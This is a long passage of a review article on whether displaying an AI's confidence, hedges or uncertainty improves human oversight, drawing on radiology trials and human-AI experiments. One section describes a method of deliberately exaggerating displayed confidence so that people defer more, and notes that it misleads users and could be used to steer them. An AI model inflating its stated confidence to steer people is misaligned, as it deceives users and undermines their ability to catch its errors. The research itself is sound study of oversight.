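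The third experiment used the same strong messages, but only 10% of the mammograms had a tumour. The warning again reduced false alarms but not missed tumours. Cancer is much rarer in real screening, so a warning might do little to prevent missed cancers there. The warning also made no clear difference in any of the experiments when a tumour had no box.

It's unclear how much of the difference came from the warning, because the other group was told to rely on the boxes, which may have increased its errors, and no group received a neutral message. The screen also showed no scores. A general warning works like giving every mark the same low score. It can make people trust the aid less overall, but it doesn't identify which marks to distrust.

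### A score that decides how many people read a scan

In the Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, the AI's score affected both what radiologists saw and how many of them read each mammogram. The software rated every examination from 1 to 10, and two radiologists read those rated 10 while one read the rest. The radiologists could see the rating, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-rated examinations. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

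*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results, in which the detection rate was higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%). Cancers diagnosed between screenings were also 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The saving in work came from assigning a second reader to only some examinations. If about a tenth of examinations get a second reader, radiologists make 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, a cut of 45%. The cut was 44% in an interim analysis.

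It is less clear why the radiologists found more cancers. Replacing two readers with one would normally lower detection, so something else must have more than made up for it. The marks and ratings on the screen are the obvious explanation, but allocating cases by score can also change how radiologists read them, because a radiologist who knows that a group of mammograms contains many cancers may become more suspicious.

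The study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggests that this effect could be large. Without AI, its radiologists found 81% of the cancers in a set where half the women had cancer, while the original radiologists had found 61% of the same cancers in ordinary screening. Other differences could explain some of that gap, such as the fact that the study radiologists' decisions had no consequences for patients. The Swedish trial can't separate the two uses of the score because it had no group where the score allocated readers but wasn't shown to them.

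Other researchers have used past examinations to simulate dividing cases between AI and radiologists, which doesn't measure any effect of displaying the AI's confidence. HealthDay's *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload* (2025) describes a Dutch model that estimated both the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. When the model's confidence was high, its estimate determined whether to recall the woman. Two radiologists read the remaining cases. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that, across more than 40,000 examinations, this approach would have reduced radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the rates of recall or cancer detection.

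*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a similar simulation from Norway. Allocating readers by the AI's score could have cut human readings by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. A score can evidently be good enough to sort cases by risk, but this doesn't show that radiologists would make better decisions if they saw it.

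### Displays that add uncertainty to an existing aid

A few recent experiments come closer to isolating the effect of displayed confidence. *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* (2023) gave everyone help from the same AI but varied how its findings were shown on chest X-rays. One display was a heatmap that was redder where the AI's confidence was higher, and another was an outline without colour coding. A heatmap also covers part of the image and attracts attention differently from an outline, so comparing the two can't show what the confidence alone contributed.

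*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison, in which nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased areas on MRI scans with and without a display of its uncertainty. With the display, their average trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and the least experienced physicians' trust rose from 2.8 to 3.7. The nine physicians also rated the outlines higher (3.7 against 3.4), and their average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds.

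This result fits both predictions about displayed confidence. The physicians may have saved time by concentrating on the uncertain parts, or they may have checked less carefully because the display made the AI seem more trustworthy. To distinguish between the two, we would need to know how many faulty outlines the physicians accepted with and without the display, which ratings of trust and quality don't measure.

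A display presented at the RSNA conference in late 2026 greatly improved cancer detection. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes how the display sorts mammograms into three zones. The "rule-in" zone is for reliable positive AI results and the "rule-out" zone for reliable negative ones. For mammograms in the "uncertain" zone, the display advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment.

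| | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| Three-zone display | 95% | 94.6% |

Negative predictive value is the share of women given a negative result who are healthy. The AI-assisted and unaided readings showed no statistically significant differences in specificity or overall area under the curve.

Hall gives the three-zone sensitivity as 95% in the main text but 93% in the summary. The negative predictive values suggest that 95% is right. The three-zone value of 94.6% means radiologists correctly cleared about 17.5 healthy women for every cancer they missed. Per 100 women with cancer, they would have cleared about 88 healthy women if they missed 5 cancers, or 123 if they missed 7. The same calculation gives 66 for standard AI and 76 for unaided reading. A sensitivity of 93% would imply a much higher specificity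 with three-zone AI, which is hard to reconcile with the finding of no significant difference. The calculation is approximate because the published figures may be averages across readers.

The results are puzzling even with the higher figure, because finding about 22 more cancers per 100 than with standard AI, without recalling many more healthy women, would normally raise the area under the curve. The study may have been too small to detect that increase. The low negative predictive value for unaided reading also shows that the test set had a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening, where more than 99% of women with a negative result are healthy. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, called for larger reader studies and tests in more diverse screening populations.

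Standard AI already shows a malignancy score, so comparing it with the three-zone display comes closer than most of this research to testing what reliability information adds. But the three-zone display also includes advice on when to follow the AI and when radiologists should rely on their own judgment. A plain reliability score would leave that decision to them and might not work as well. The advice for the uncertain zone helps only if radiologists judge those mammograms better on their own than with standard AI, and the overall averages don't show whether they did.

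## What happens in experiments when people see an AI's confidence?

Experiments outside medicine can isolate the effect of a confidence score more easily than most of the radiology studies did, because researchers can give everyone the same advice and vary only its stated confidence. Since the AI is often simulated, they can also make the confidence wrong on purpose. In most of these experiments, people follow advice more often when its stated confidence is higher, but results are mixed on whether they make better decisions as a result.

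### Pilots and an icing aid

Ice on an aircraft can make it stall, or suddenly lose lift. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a confidence reading that changed continually during the flight.

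The pilots who saw the changing reading had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working.

Few later experiments make such a useful comparison. Both groups had the aid, and knowing its overall reliability is like seeing the same score on every case, so the benefit probably came from the moment-to-moment information. But the pilots also had evidence that a radiologist lacks, because they could soon see from the aircraft whether a response was working. A low confidence reading may have helped them recognise that the aid was wrong. The experiment tested only 15 instructors in each group, so it doesn't show how less experienced pilots would do.

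### Well-placed trust without better decisions

In the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people also used the scores sensibly, but their accuracy did not improve. Participants practised on 20 profiles and then judged 40 more. For each one, they made their own prediction, saw information from the AI, and chose which prediction to submit. They earned 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Half of the participants saw the AI's confidence as a frequency, such as being correct 8 times out of 10 on similar people.

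Participants who saw no confidence scores switched to the AI's prediction about equally often, however confident it was. Those who saw scores switched much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%. They did so even in a version of the task where they had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's prediction. Their trust therefore followed the AI's reliability, as the designers of such displays intend.

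Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the AI and people often making errors on the same profiles. When the AI was very confident, most participants already agreed with it, so they had few answers to change. When it was unsure, the profile was usually hard for participants too. Participants were right on 65% of the profiles and the AI on 75%.

The possible gain was also small. The researchers chose eight profiles from each ten-point band of AI confidence between 50% and 100%. In the lowest band, a calibrated AI is right about 55% of the time. If participants had been right 65% of the time in that band, deciding those cases themselves would have raised accuracy by 10 points on a fifth of the profiles, or 2 points overall. An experiment with 36 people in each group could easily miss a gain of that size.

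Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by training a second AI without data on marital status, the most informative attribute. These participants could see that attribute and knew that the AI couldn't. However, leaving it out only lowered the AI's accuracy on ordinary test cases from 84% to 83%, so people had little to add. In a small follow-up, nine people saw a chart instead of a confidence score. The chart showed how each attribute had influenced the prediction, but people switched about as often when the AI's confidence was low as when it was high, so the chart was not a substitute for the score.

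### Scores that are ten points off

The income experiment used well-calibrated scores, which many real systems lack. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested poor calibration in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people to identify whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was a script that gave the right answer 70% of the time. Its confidence averaged 60% for a third of the participants, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest. Everyone judged 10 practice photographs and 30 in the main task without learning the right answers.

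Most people who had a miscalibrated AI thought its confidence was about right, and they trusted it about as much as other participants trusted the calibrated one. But people took the underconfident AI's advice 40% of the time, compared with 57% for the calibrated AI and 70% for the overconfident one.

In a second experiment with 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants before the practice round whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants also got feedback after each practice photograph and a summary of overall accuracy at the end of the round. They again got no feedback on the 30 photographs in the main task.

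| AI's average confidence | Noticed the miscalibration, no warning | Noticed it, with warning | Gain in accuracy, no warning | Gain in accuracy, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 76% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | – | – | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 74% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

The warning helped people notice the problem but did not significantly improve their accuracy. With the overconfident AI, the paper's measure of over-reliance fell from 41% to 32%, but its measure of under-reliance rose from 73% to 80%, roughly offsetting the drop.

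People seem to have taken the warning as a reason to distrust the AI in general. They rated its predictions as less trustworthy even though it was right just as often as before. The average rating fell from 5.0 to 4.4 even for the underconfident AI, although the warning meant that this AI was better than its confidence scores suggested. Li and colleagues compare this to how people judge coworkers, who can seem arrogant when overconfident and unskilled when underconfident.

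The warning also gave people a poor idea of how much to discount the AI's confidence. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that displays 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the real gap was 10. A participant who took the example literally would have read 80% as 60%, which is below the AI's true accuracy. Ten practice photographs were also too few to reveal the right correction, because an AI that is right 80% of the time will get 7 or fewer out of 10 right about a third of the time. By the usual statistical standards, a person would need to know the outcome of roughly 140 cases to tell reliably that an AI displaying 80% confidence is right only 70% of the time.

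Because participants received the warning and the practice feedback together, we can't tell which lowered trust. The researchers also ran the two experiments separately, so they did not randomly assign people to be warned or not.

People were right on 65.1% of these photographs without help, so the gain of 11.9 points with calibrated scores would take them to about 77%, which is better than either they or the AI could do alone. However, everyone in both experiments saw a percentage, and people might have done just as well with the same suggestions and no percentage.

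### High confidence on wrong answers

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), tested a more extreme mismatch. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle, saw an AI's suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on half the puzzles. In a pilot, people working alone got only about 26% right.

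On 8 puzzles, the AI's suggestion was either correct and labelled high confidence or wrong and labelled low confidence. On 7, it was either correct and labelled low confidence or wrong and labelled high confidence. The other 5 suggestions were labelled medium confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the 8 puzzles where the label matched the suggestion's correctness and by 2 points on the 7 where it didn't.

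The paper also reports the ratio of how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one to how often they kept the right answer. This ratio was 0.14 when the wrong suggestion had low confidence and 0.46 when it had high confidence. A similar ratio compares how often people kept a wrong answer with how often they switched to the AI's right one. It was 0.53 when the AI had high confidence and 5.96 when it had low confidence, so people with a wrong answer usually rejected correct suggestions labeled as low confidence.

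Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "calibrated", but they apply the word to single answers. By that standard, any wrong answer marked 95% is miscalibrated, even if 95% of the answers with that score are right. The matching and mismatched labels actually differ in discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The matching labels show high confidence for every right answer and low confidence for every wrong one, and the mismatched labels do the reverse.

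This makes the contrast between 20 points and 2 less surprising. People tended to accept suggestions with high confidence labels and reject those with low ones, and the researchers had designed the puzzles so that this helped on some and hurt on others. The experiment is more useful as a measure of how strongly a label influences people. A wrong suggestion did much more harm with a high label than with a low one, which matches the rival prediction about displayed confidence.

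The size of the effect is less certain, because everyone solved the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels. If the puzzles with misleading labels were harder or had more tempting wrong answers, that could account for some of the difference. It might also explain why wrong suggestions with medium confidence misled people least often (0.07).

No participant saw the AI's suggestions without a label, so the study can't show that displaying confidence is better than not displaying it. Across the 15 puzzles with high or low labels, accuracy rose by about 12 points. But the AI was correct about twice as often as people working alone, so unlabeled suggestions could have produced a similar gain.

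### The case for exaggerating confidence

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that a display that overstates an AI's confidence can improve people's decisions when they give its advice too little weight, as the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues did.

Their participants answered two-choice questions about paintings, city photographs, sarcastic comments and people's incomes. They marked their answer and certainty on a sliding scale, saw the AI's position on the same scale, and could then move their own. The "AI" was the average answer of an earlier group of people. It was right on 78% to 90% of the questions, depending on the task, while individuals were right on 64% to 73%.

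Vodrahalli and colleagues first recorded how people responded to accurate scores. About half the time, people did not adjust their answer at all. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and used it to search for the distortion that would lead to the best final answers. The distortion works on log-odds:

log-odds(displayed) = α × log-odds(AI's confidence) + β.

A larger α stretches the scores, and a positive β raises all of them. For example, with α = 1 and β = 1, an answer with 50% confidence would appear as 73%. The formula never changes which answer the AI recommends or the order of the scores.

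The exaggerated scores improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks among American participants. The researchers then tested the same exaggeration on 100 people in Britain, whose final accuracy was 8.5 points higher with the exaggerated scores on paintings and 1.7 points higher on cities. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the American and British data.

Exaggeration worked here because the AI was much better than the people it advised. On the paintings, the AI was right 90% of the time and individuals 64%. If their errors were independent, the AI would be right in about 84% of the cases where the two disagreed. If exaggeration led someone to defer to the AI in ten more of those cases, they would correct about eight of their own errors and accept about two of the AI's. Their accuracy would rise, but so would their over-reliance. Exaggeration therefore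 makes sense if the aim is the best average result, but it is a poor way to help someone whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

Fregosi and colleagues object that mismatched confidence increased both over-reliance and under-reliance in their experiment. They warn that exaggerating confidence could harm decisions when the stakes are high and people can't see the mismatch. Their evidence doesn't quite apply to the exaggeration that Vodrahalli and colleagues tested, which kept the scores in the same order. The mismatched labels in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment showed higher confidence for wrong answers than for right ones.

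The city experiment by Li and colleagues tests the objection better. In that experiment, raising the AI's average confidence score by 10 points cut the gain in accuracy from 11.9 points to 7.2. The AI was right on 70% of the photographs and people on 65%, so people had much less to gain from deferring to it. Exaggerating confidence may therefore help people who are much less accurate than the AI but harm those who are nearly as accurate.

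The display tested by Vodrahalli and colleagues also raises an ethical objection because it can mislead users. They agree that it can, and say the method is not suitable for practical use. They didn't test it on experts or study how people adapt to it over time. Li and colleagues add that someone who controls the scores could use the same technique to steer people into choices that harm them.

### Adjusting for how people perceive probabilities

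A related proposal distorts the displayed number so that people perceive the true one. It draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make decisions under risk. According to the theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A standard formula for the perceived probability *w* of a stated probability *p* is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ ÷ (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ),

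where γ sets the strength of the distortion. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, used a γ of 0.71, which an earlier survey had estimated for Americans. At that value, people perceive a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. The researchers applied an approximate inverse of the formula, so a display has to show more than 90% for people to perceive an 80% chance correctly.

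In one study, 150 people saw rain forecasts and 175 saw predictions of whether a borrower would repay a loan. Participants rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity or approve the loan, then learned what had happened. Each person saw 20 cases with one kind of probability, such as the neural network's original output, a calibrated version, or a calibrated version with an added correction.

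Calibration alone hardly changed how closely people's decisions followed the predictions. Decisions correlated significantly more strongly with predictions when the researchers also applied the correction to the calibrated probabilities. Participants' trust ratings were about the same either way.

The finding about calibration is weaker than it sounds because the change was probably too small for most people to notice over 20 cases. Calibration cut the average error in the network's probabilities from about 9 percentage points to less than 1 for rain, and from about 6 points to less than 1 for loans.

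The correction may not improve decisions either. Nizri and colleagues measured whether people's decisions followed the predictions, not whether the decisions were right. In the rain task, participants had no other information about the weather, so following a good forecast was sensible. An overseer usually has some evidence of their own, and a display that makes them follow the AI more closely could also make them accept more of its errors.

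### Learning from the right answer after every trial

People who use an AI for long enough might learn to correct its confidence scores themselves. Li and Steyvers tested this with 200 people over 50 trials. On each trial, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots. An AI then stated which colour had the most dots and how confident it was. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether their judgment was correct.

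The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could not check the AI's answer by looking and could only learn what its scores meant. The AI was right half the time in every group. Its scores were ordinary for one group, too high for another and too low for a third. A fourth group saw a reversed scale, on which the AI was usually right when its confidence was low and wrong when it was high.

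| AI's scores | Best rule for judging the AI right | Accuracy in first 10 trials | Accuracy in last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Score above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Score above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Score above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Score below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at the start and 19% at the end. By the last ten trials, they were about as accurate as the people with standard scores.

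Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a model in which two numbers determine how accurate a person believes the AI to be:

log-odds(believed accuracy) = *b* + *w* × log-odds(displayed confidence).

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they respond to its score. After each trial, both numbers change in proportion to the person's error, which is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus the accuracy they expected.

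For example, people with the overconfident AI started with a *b* of about 0.62. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, so *w* doesn't matter, and they would have believed an answer marked 50% was 65% likely to be right. If that answer turned out to be wrong, the error would be −0.65. Their learning rate for *b* after a wrong answer was about 0.46, so *b* would fall by 0.30, and they would believe the next answer marked 50% was only 58% likely to be right. By the fiftieth trial, *b* had dropped to −1.9, at which point they would believe an answer marked 50% was 13% likely to be right.

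The reversed scale was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people were still no more than 60% accurate over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Those who failed to learn the scale had a *w* of almost exactly zero by the end, so they had stopped following the scores but had not learned to read them backwards. The successful learners had changed *w* from positive to negative. People can apparently correct for scores that are too high or too low much more easily than for reversed scores.

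The task was easier than real supervision in several ways. An ideal observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time from its scores alone, and few real scores separate right answers from wrong ones that well. The AI was also wrong half the time, so participants saw about 25 errors in a few minutes. An overseer whose AI is wrong once in a hundred cases would have to review about 2,500 cases to see as many.

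Most importantly, participants received feedback after every trial, which overseers rarely get. In the model, people cannot learn without seeing an outcome, because there is no error to learn from. This may be why only about a quarter of the people in the city experiment noticed the miscalibration when they had no feedback. Overseers may also see a one-sided sample of outcomes. Radiologists hear about false alarms much sooner than about missed cancers, so they could learn to discount the AI's false marks without learning how often its reassuring scores are wrong.

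These results also suggest that the benefits of exaggerating an AI's confidence might not last. People who regularly find out whether the AI was right should learn to discount inflated scores, as the participants with the overconfident AI did. Participants in the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues got no such feedback on individual questions.

### Averages over many experiments

The largest summary of this research, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found no clear effect of displayed confidence. It combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and compared people working with an AI to whichever of the two did better alone. It reported the difference as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap in average performance divided by the spread between individuals. A *g* of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium, and a negative value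 means the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

| | Results included | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
| AI's confidence not shown | 269 | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |

The average was closer to zero when people saw the AI's confidence than when they didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. In both cases, people did better with the AI than alone (*g* of 0.59 when they saw its confidence and 0.66 when they didn't). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should focus less on displays of confidence and more on other factors, such as whether the person or the AI is better at the task. The combination beat both the person and the AI alone when people were more accurate than the AI (*g* of 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (−0.54).

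In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, people were right on 81% of bird photographs and an AI on 73%, and together they reached 90%. The researchers who ran it also tested people on fake hotel reviews, where people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

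The lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that displayed confidence makes no difference. The comparison is mostly between experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The researchers had also not committed in advance to testing the effect of displayed confidence. And the average combines all kinds of scores, so if good scores help and misleading ones harm, as the experiments on miscalibration suggest, the two effects could partly cancel.

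Most of these experiments also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis for *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only 10 included conditions where participants were told the right answers. The average *g* was 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without, but the evidence for a difference was tentative. The difference was larger when people also saw explanations of the AI's output (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

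Feedback may not have caused these differences, because none of the 74 papers compared people who received it with otherwise identical people who did not. In three studies for which Berger and colleagues had detailed data, people learned to side with the better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from. The typical experiment in the meta-analysis was a single session of about 30 trials, in which people had no practice and were not shown the right answers. The meta-analysis's averages therefore mostly describe people who had just started using the AI and could not find out how reliable its scores were.

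## Do a language model's expressions of doubt help people reject its wrong answers?

Most chatbot users never see a confidence score, so they judge how far to trust an answer from its text alone. *U-Lens* (2026) explains that verbal signs of uncertainty are especially noticeable in these systems because people already interact with the systems through text. The most obvious signs are hedges, phrases such as "possibly" or "I'm not sure" that weaken a statement. Fluency and length also affect trust, although a wrong answer can be long and fluent too.

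Hedges can lower acceptance by making people more sceptical of all an AI's answers or more selective about which ones they accept. Suppose that without hedges, people accept 90 of an AI's 100 right answers and 60 of its 100 wrong ones. General scepticism might reduce those numbers to 70 and 40, while selectivity might reduce them to 88 and 35. Over-reliance falls in both cases, but general scepticism doesn't improve accuracy here. On yes-or-no questions, sceptical people would correct 20 more of the AI's errors but also reject 20 more of its right answers. If nine in ten of the AI's answers were right, the same scepticism would lower accuracy by 16 percentage points.

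### Longer answers, more trust

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge from an answer's text whether it is right. Their 301 participants read answers from three older models and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the probability the model had computed. Given one right and one wrong answer, the model's probability was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their own estimates were higher for the right answer only about 59% to 60% of the time, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

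In a second experiment, the models' answers began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever the model's actual confidence. The researchers also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest answers had no explanation, only the confidence phrase and the answer. People trusted answers more when the wording was surer. They also trusted answers with longer explanations more, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the area under the curve was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

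Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of honest wording by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, people were better at telling which of the model's answers were right, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They usually knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

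### "I'm not sure, but..."

An AI's expressions of doubt should be more useful when people can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that were hard to answer with a quick search. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot. They could follow its links or search for themselves. The AI was right on four of the eight.

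For one group, half of the AI's answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems...". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge didn't indicate whether the answer was right.

| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
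| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4%* | 74.2% |

\* Share of answers that happened to match the AI's.

First-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of hedge. People seem to have understood them differently. Those who saw first-person hedges more often attributed the doubt to the AI's limitations (20.7% against 7.4%), while those who saw impersonal ones more often attributed it to a hard question or conflicting sources.

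Although the hedges were random, they apparently helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people searched the internet for 34% of the questions with hedged answers and 23% of the others. Some of this caution seems to have spread to answers without a hedge. The first-person group answered 73.6% of the unhedged questions correctly, close to its 75.7% on the hedged ones and about ten percentage points higher than the group that never saw a hedge.

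This pattern may explain a disagreement about the experiment. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises it as showing that hedges lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. That fits the comparison of hedged and unhedged answers within a group, but not the comparison between groups, where accuracy rose by nine points.

People still relied too much on the AI, accepting 48% of its wrong answers even when it hedged in the first person. The group without AI did at least as well as any other, partly because it searched the internet for 93% of its answers, compared with 19% for people who saw the AI without hedges. A more accurate AI would probably change this result, since this one was right only half the time.

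Random hedges would also be less useful if the AI were more accurate. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered acceptance of right answers by 3.0 points and of wrong answers by 8.4 points. If people always reacted this way, hedges would raise accuracy only if the AI was right on less than about 74% of the hedged answers (8.4 ÷ 11.4). For impersonal hedges, the limit would be about 57%. An AI that is right 95% of the time would therefore need to concentrate its hedges on the answers most likely to be wrong.

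### Doubt in the right place

Poelitz and colleagues tested how much the placement of hedges matters. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it from 24 similar ones. The person can't see the AI's choice and has to rely on its message. The researchers had 210 people read these exchanges and say whether they would accept the AI's move. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

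With the AI's original messages, people accepted 79% of its right moves and 78% of its wrong ones, so they couldn't tell which were right. The messages often just repeated the person's own vague description. Adding a precise description of the chosen piece cut acceptance of wrong moves to 57% and left acceptance of right moves at 79%. People became more selective without any expression of doubt from the AI, because they could compare the chosen piece with what they had asked for.

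Another group saw the same descriptions with hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. They accepted wrong moves even less often, 36% of the time, and did about as well as a group that could see the AI's board. No real system could place its hedges this way, because that would require knowing which moves were wrong.

The last group saw hedges wherever the AI's own estimates showed high uncertainty, which was on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Almost two-thirds of all the moves were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have been nearly as accurate. Acceptance of the 13 hedged right moves fell from 87% to 49%. Overall, people became slightly less likely to accept wrong moves and much less likely to accept right ones, although the differences from the group with descriptions alone were not statistically significant.

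Replacing words with scores doesn't solve this problem. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) adapted the medical experiment for 192 people. Some saw an uncertainty score that the model had stated for its whole answer. Others saw red highlights on words to which the model had given a low probability. Neither display improved participants' accuracy.

The table compares acceptance with and without each sign of doubt in these three experiments. The last column shows how much the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers changed. A positive number means people became more selective.

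| Sign of doubt | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions: random first-person hedges | 92% → 89% | 56% → 48% | +5 points |
| Medical questions: random impersonal hedges | 95% → 83% | 67% → 52% | +4 points |
| Puzzle: hedges only on wrong moves | 79% → 74% | 57% → 36% | +16 points |
| Puzzle: hedges where the AI was unsure | 79% → 60% | 57% → 50% | −12 points |
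| Medical questions: score for whole answer | 83% → 77% | 52% → 55% | −10 points |
| Medical questions: highlighted words | 83% → 89% | 52% → 57% | 0 points |

Only the hedges placed using the right answers clearly made people more selective about which answers they accepted. Impersonal hedges mostly made people more sceptical. Highlighted words made them more trusting in general, perhaps because the unhighlighted words looked as if someone had checked them. The small changes are uncertain, because those for the medical hedges come from an exploratory analysis, and Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant difference between displays in how strongly acceptance depended on whether the AI was right.

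Some participants in that experiment saw a diagram with a separate score for each step of the AI's reasoning. They clicked on the AI's links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores. People may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. If so, it had the opposite effect to the first-person hedges, which led people to search.

### Confidence in one's own answer

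An AI's doubt can also make people less sure of themselves. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people were slightly less confident in their own final answers when the AI had hedged (4.26 against 4.42 out of 5 in the first-person group). The score for the whole answer had a similar effect in the later medical experiment. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes another experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed. People who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident after it was gone, and feedback on their answers only partly corrected this.

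People can reasonably be less confident if a hedge is a sign that a question is hard. But if they base their confidence on the AI's and then treat it as independent support for the AI's answer, they make the double-counting mistake described by Amin and colleagues. Recording the person's judgment first would avoid this, at least for that case.

### When people have other evidence

Stated confidence matters less when people have better ways to judge an answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players in tournaments with AI teammates. On team questions, the players agreed on an answer, then saw two AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer. One researcher watched the recordings and noted the players' reasons.

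Players who revised their answers relied on agreement between AIs in 54.8% of decisions and on their own knowledge in 35.0%. They relied on confidence scores in only 2.2%, and when they did, they were right 52.3% of the time. A higher score did not strongly predict a switch to the AI's answer. The players had good reason to ignore the scores, which came from 16 systems built by different people. In one case, one AI gave the wrong chemical element with 93% confidence, while another gave the right one with 87%.

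The teams did well without relying on the scores. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final ones 81.7%, more than the 77.6% they would have got by always choosing the better of the two AI answers. They also improved from round to round at choosing the right AI when the two disagreed. But when one AI repeated a team's own wrong answer and the other AI was right, the team usually kept the wrong answer. The study was observational, so it can't show what the teams would have done without scores.

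People in a fact-checking experiment responded to stated certainty. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims with an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents to read. People could use the verdict or ask for more research. They used the verdict 62.6% of the time when certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low. By design, high certainty was equally common on right and wrong verdicts, so it could not help people tell which verdicts were wrong.

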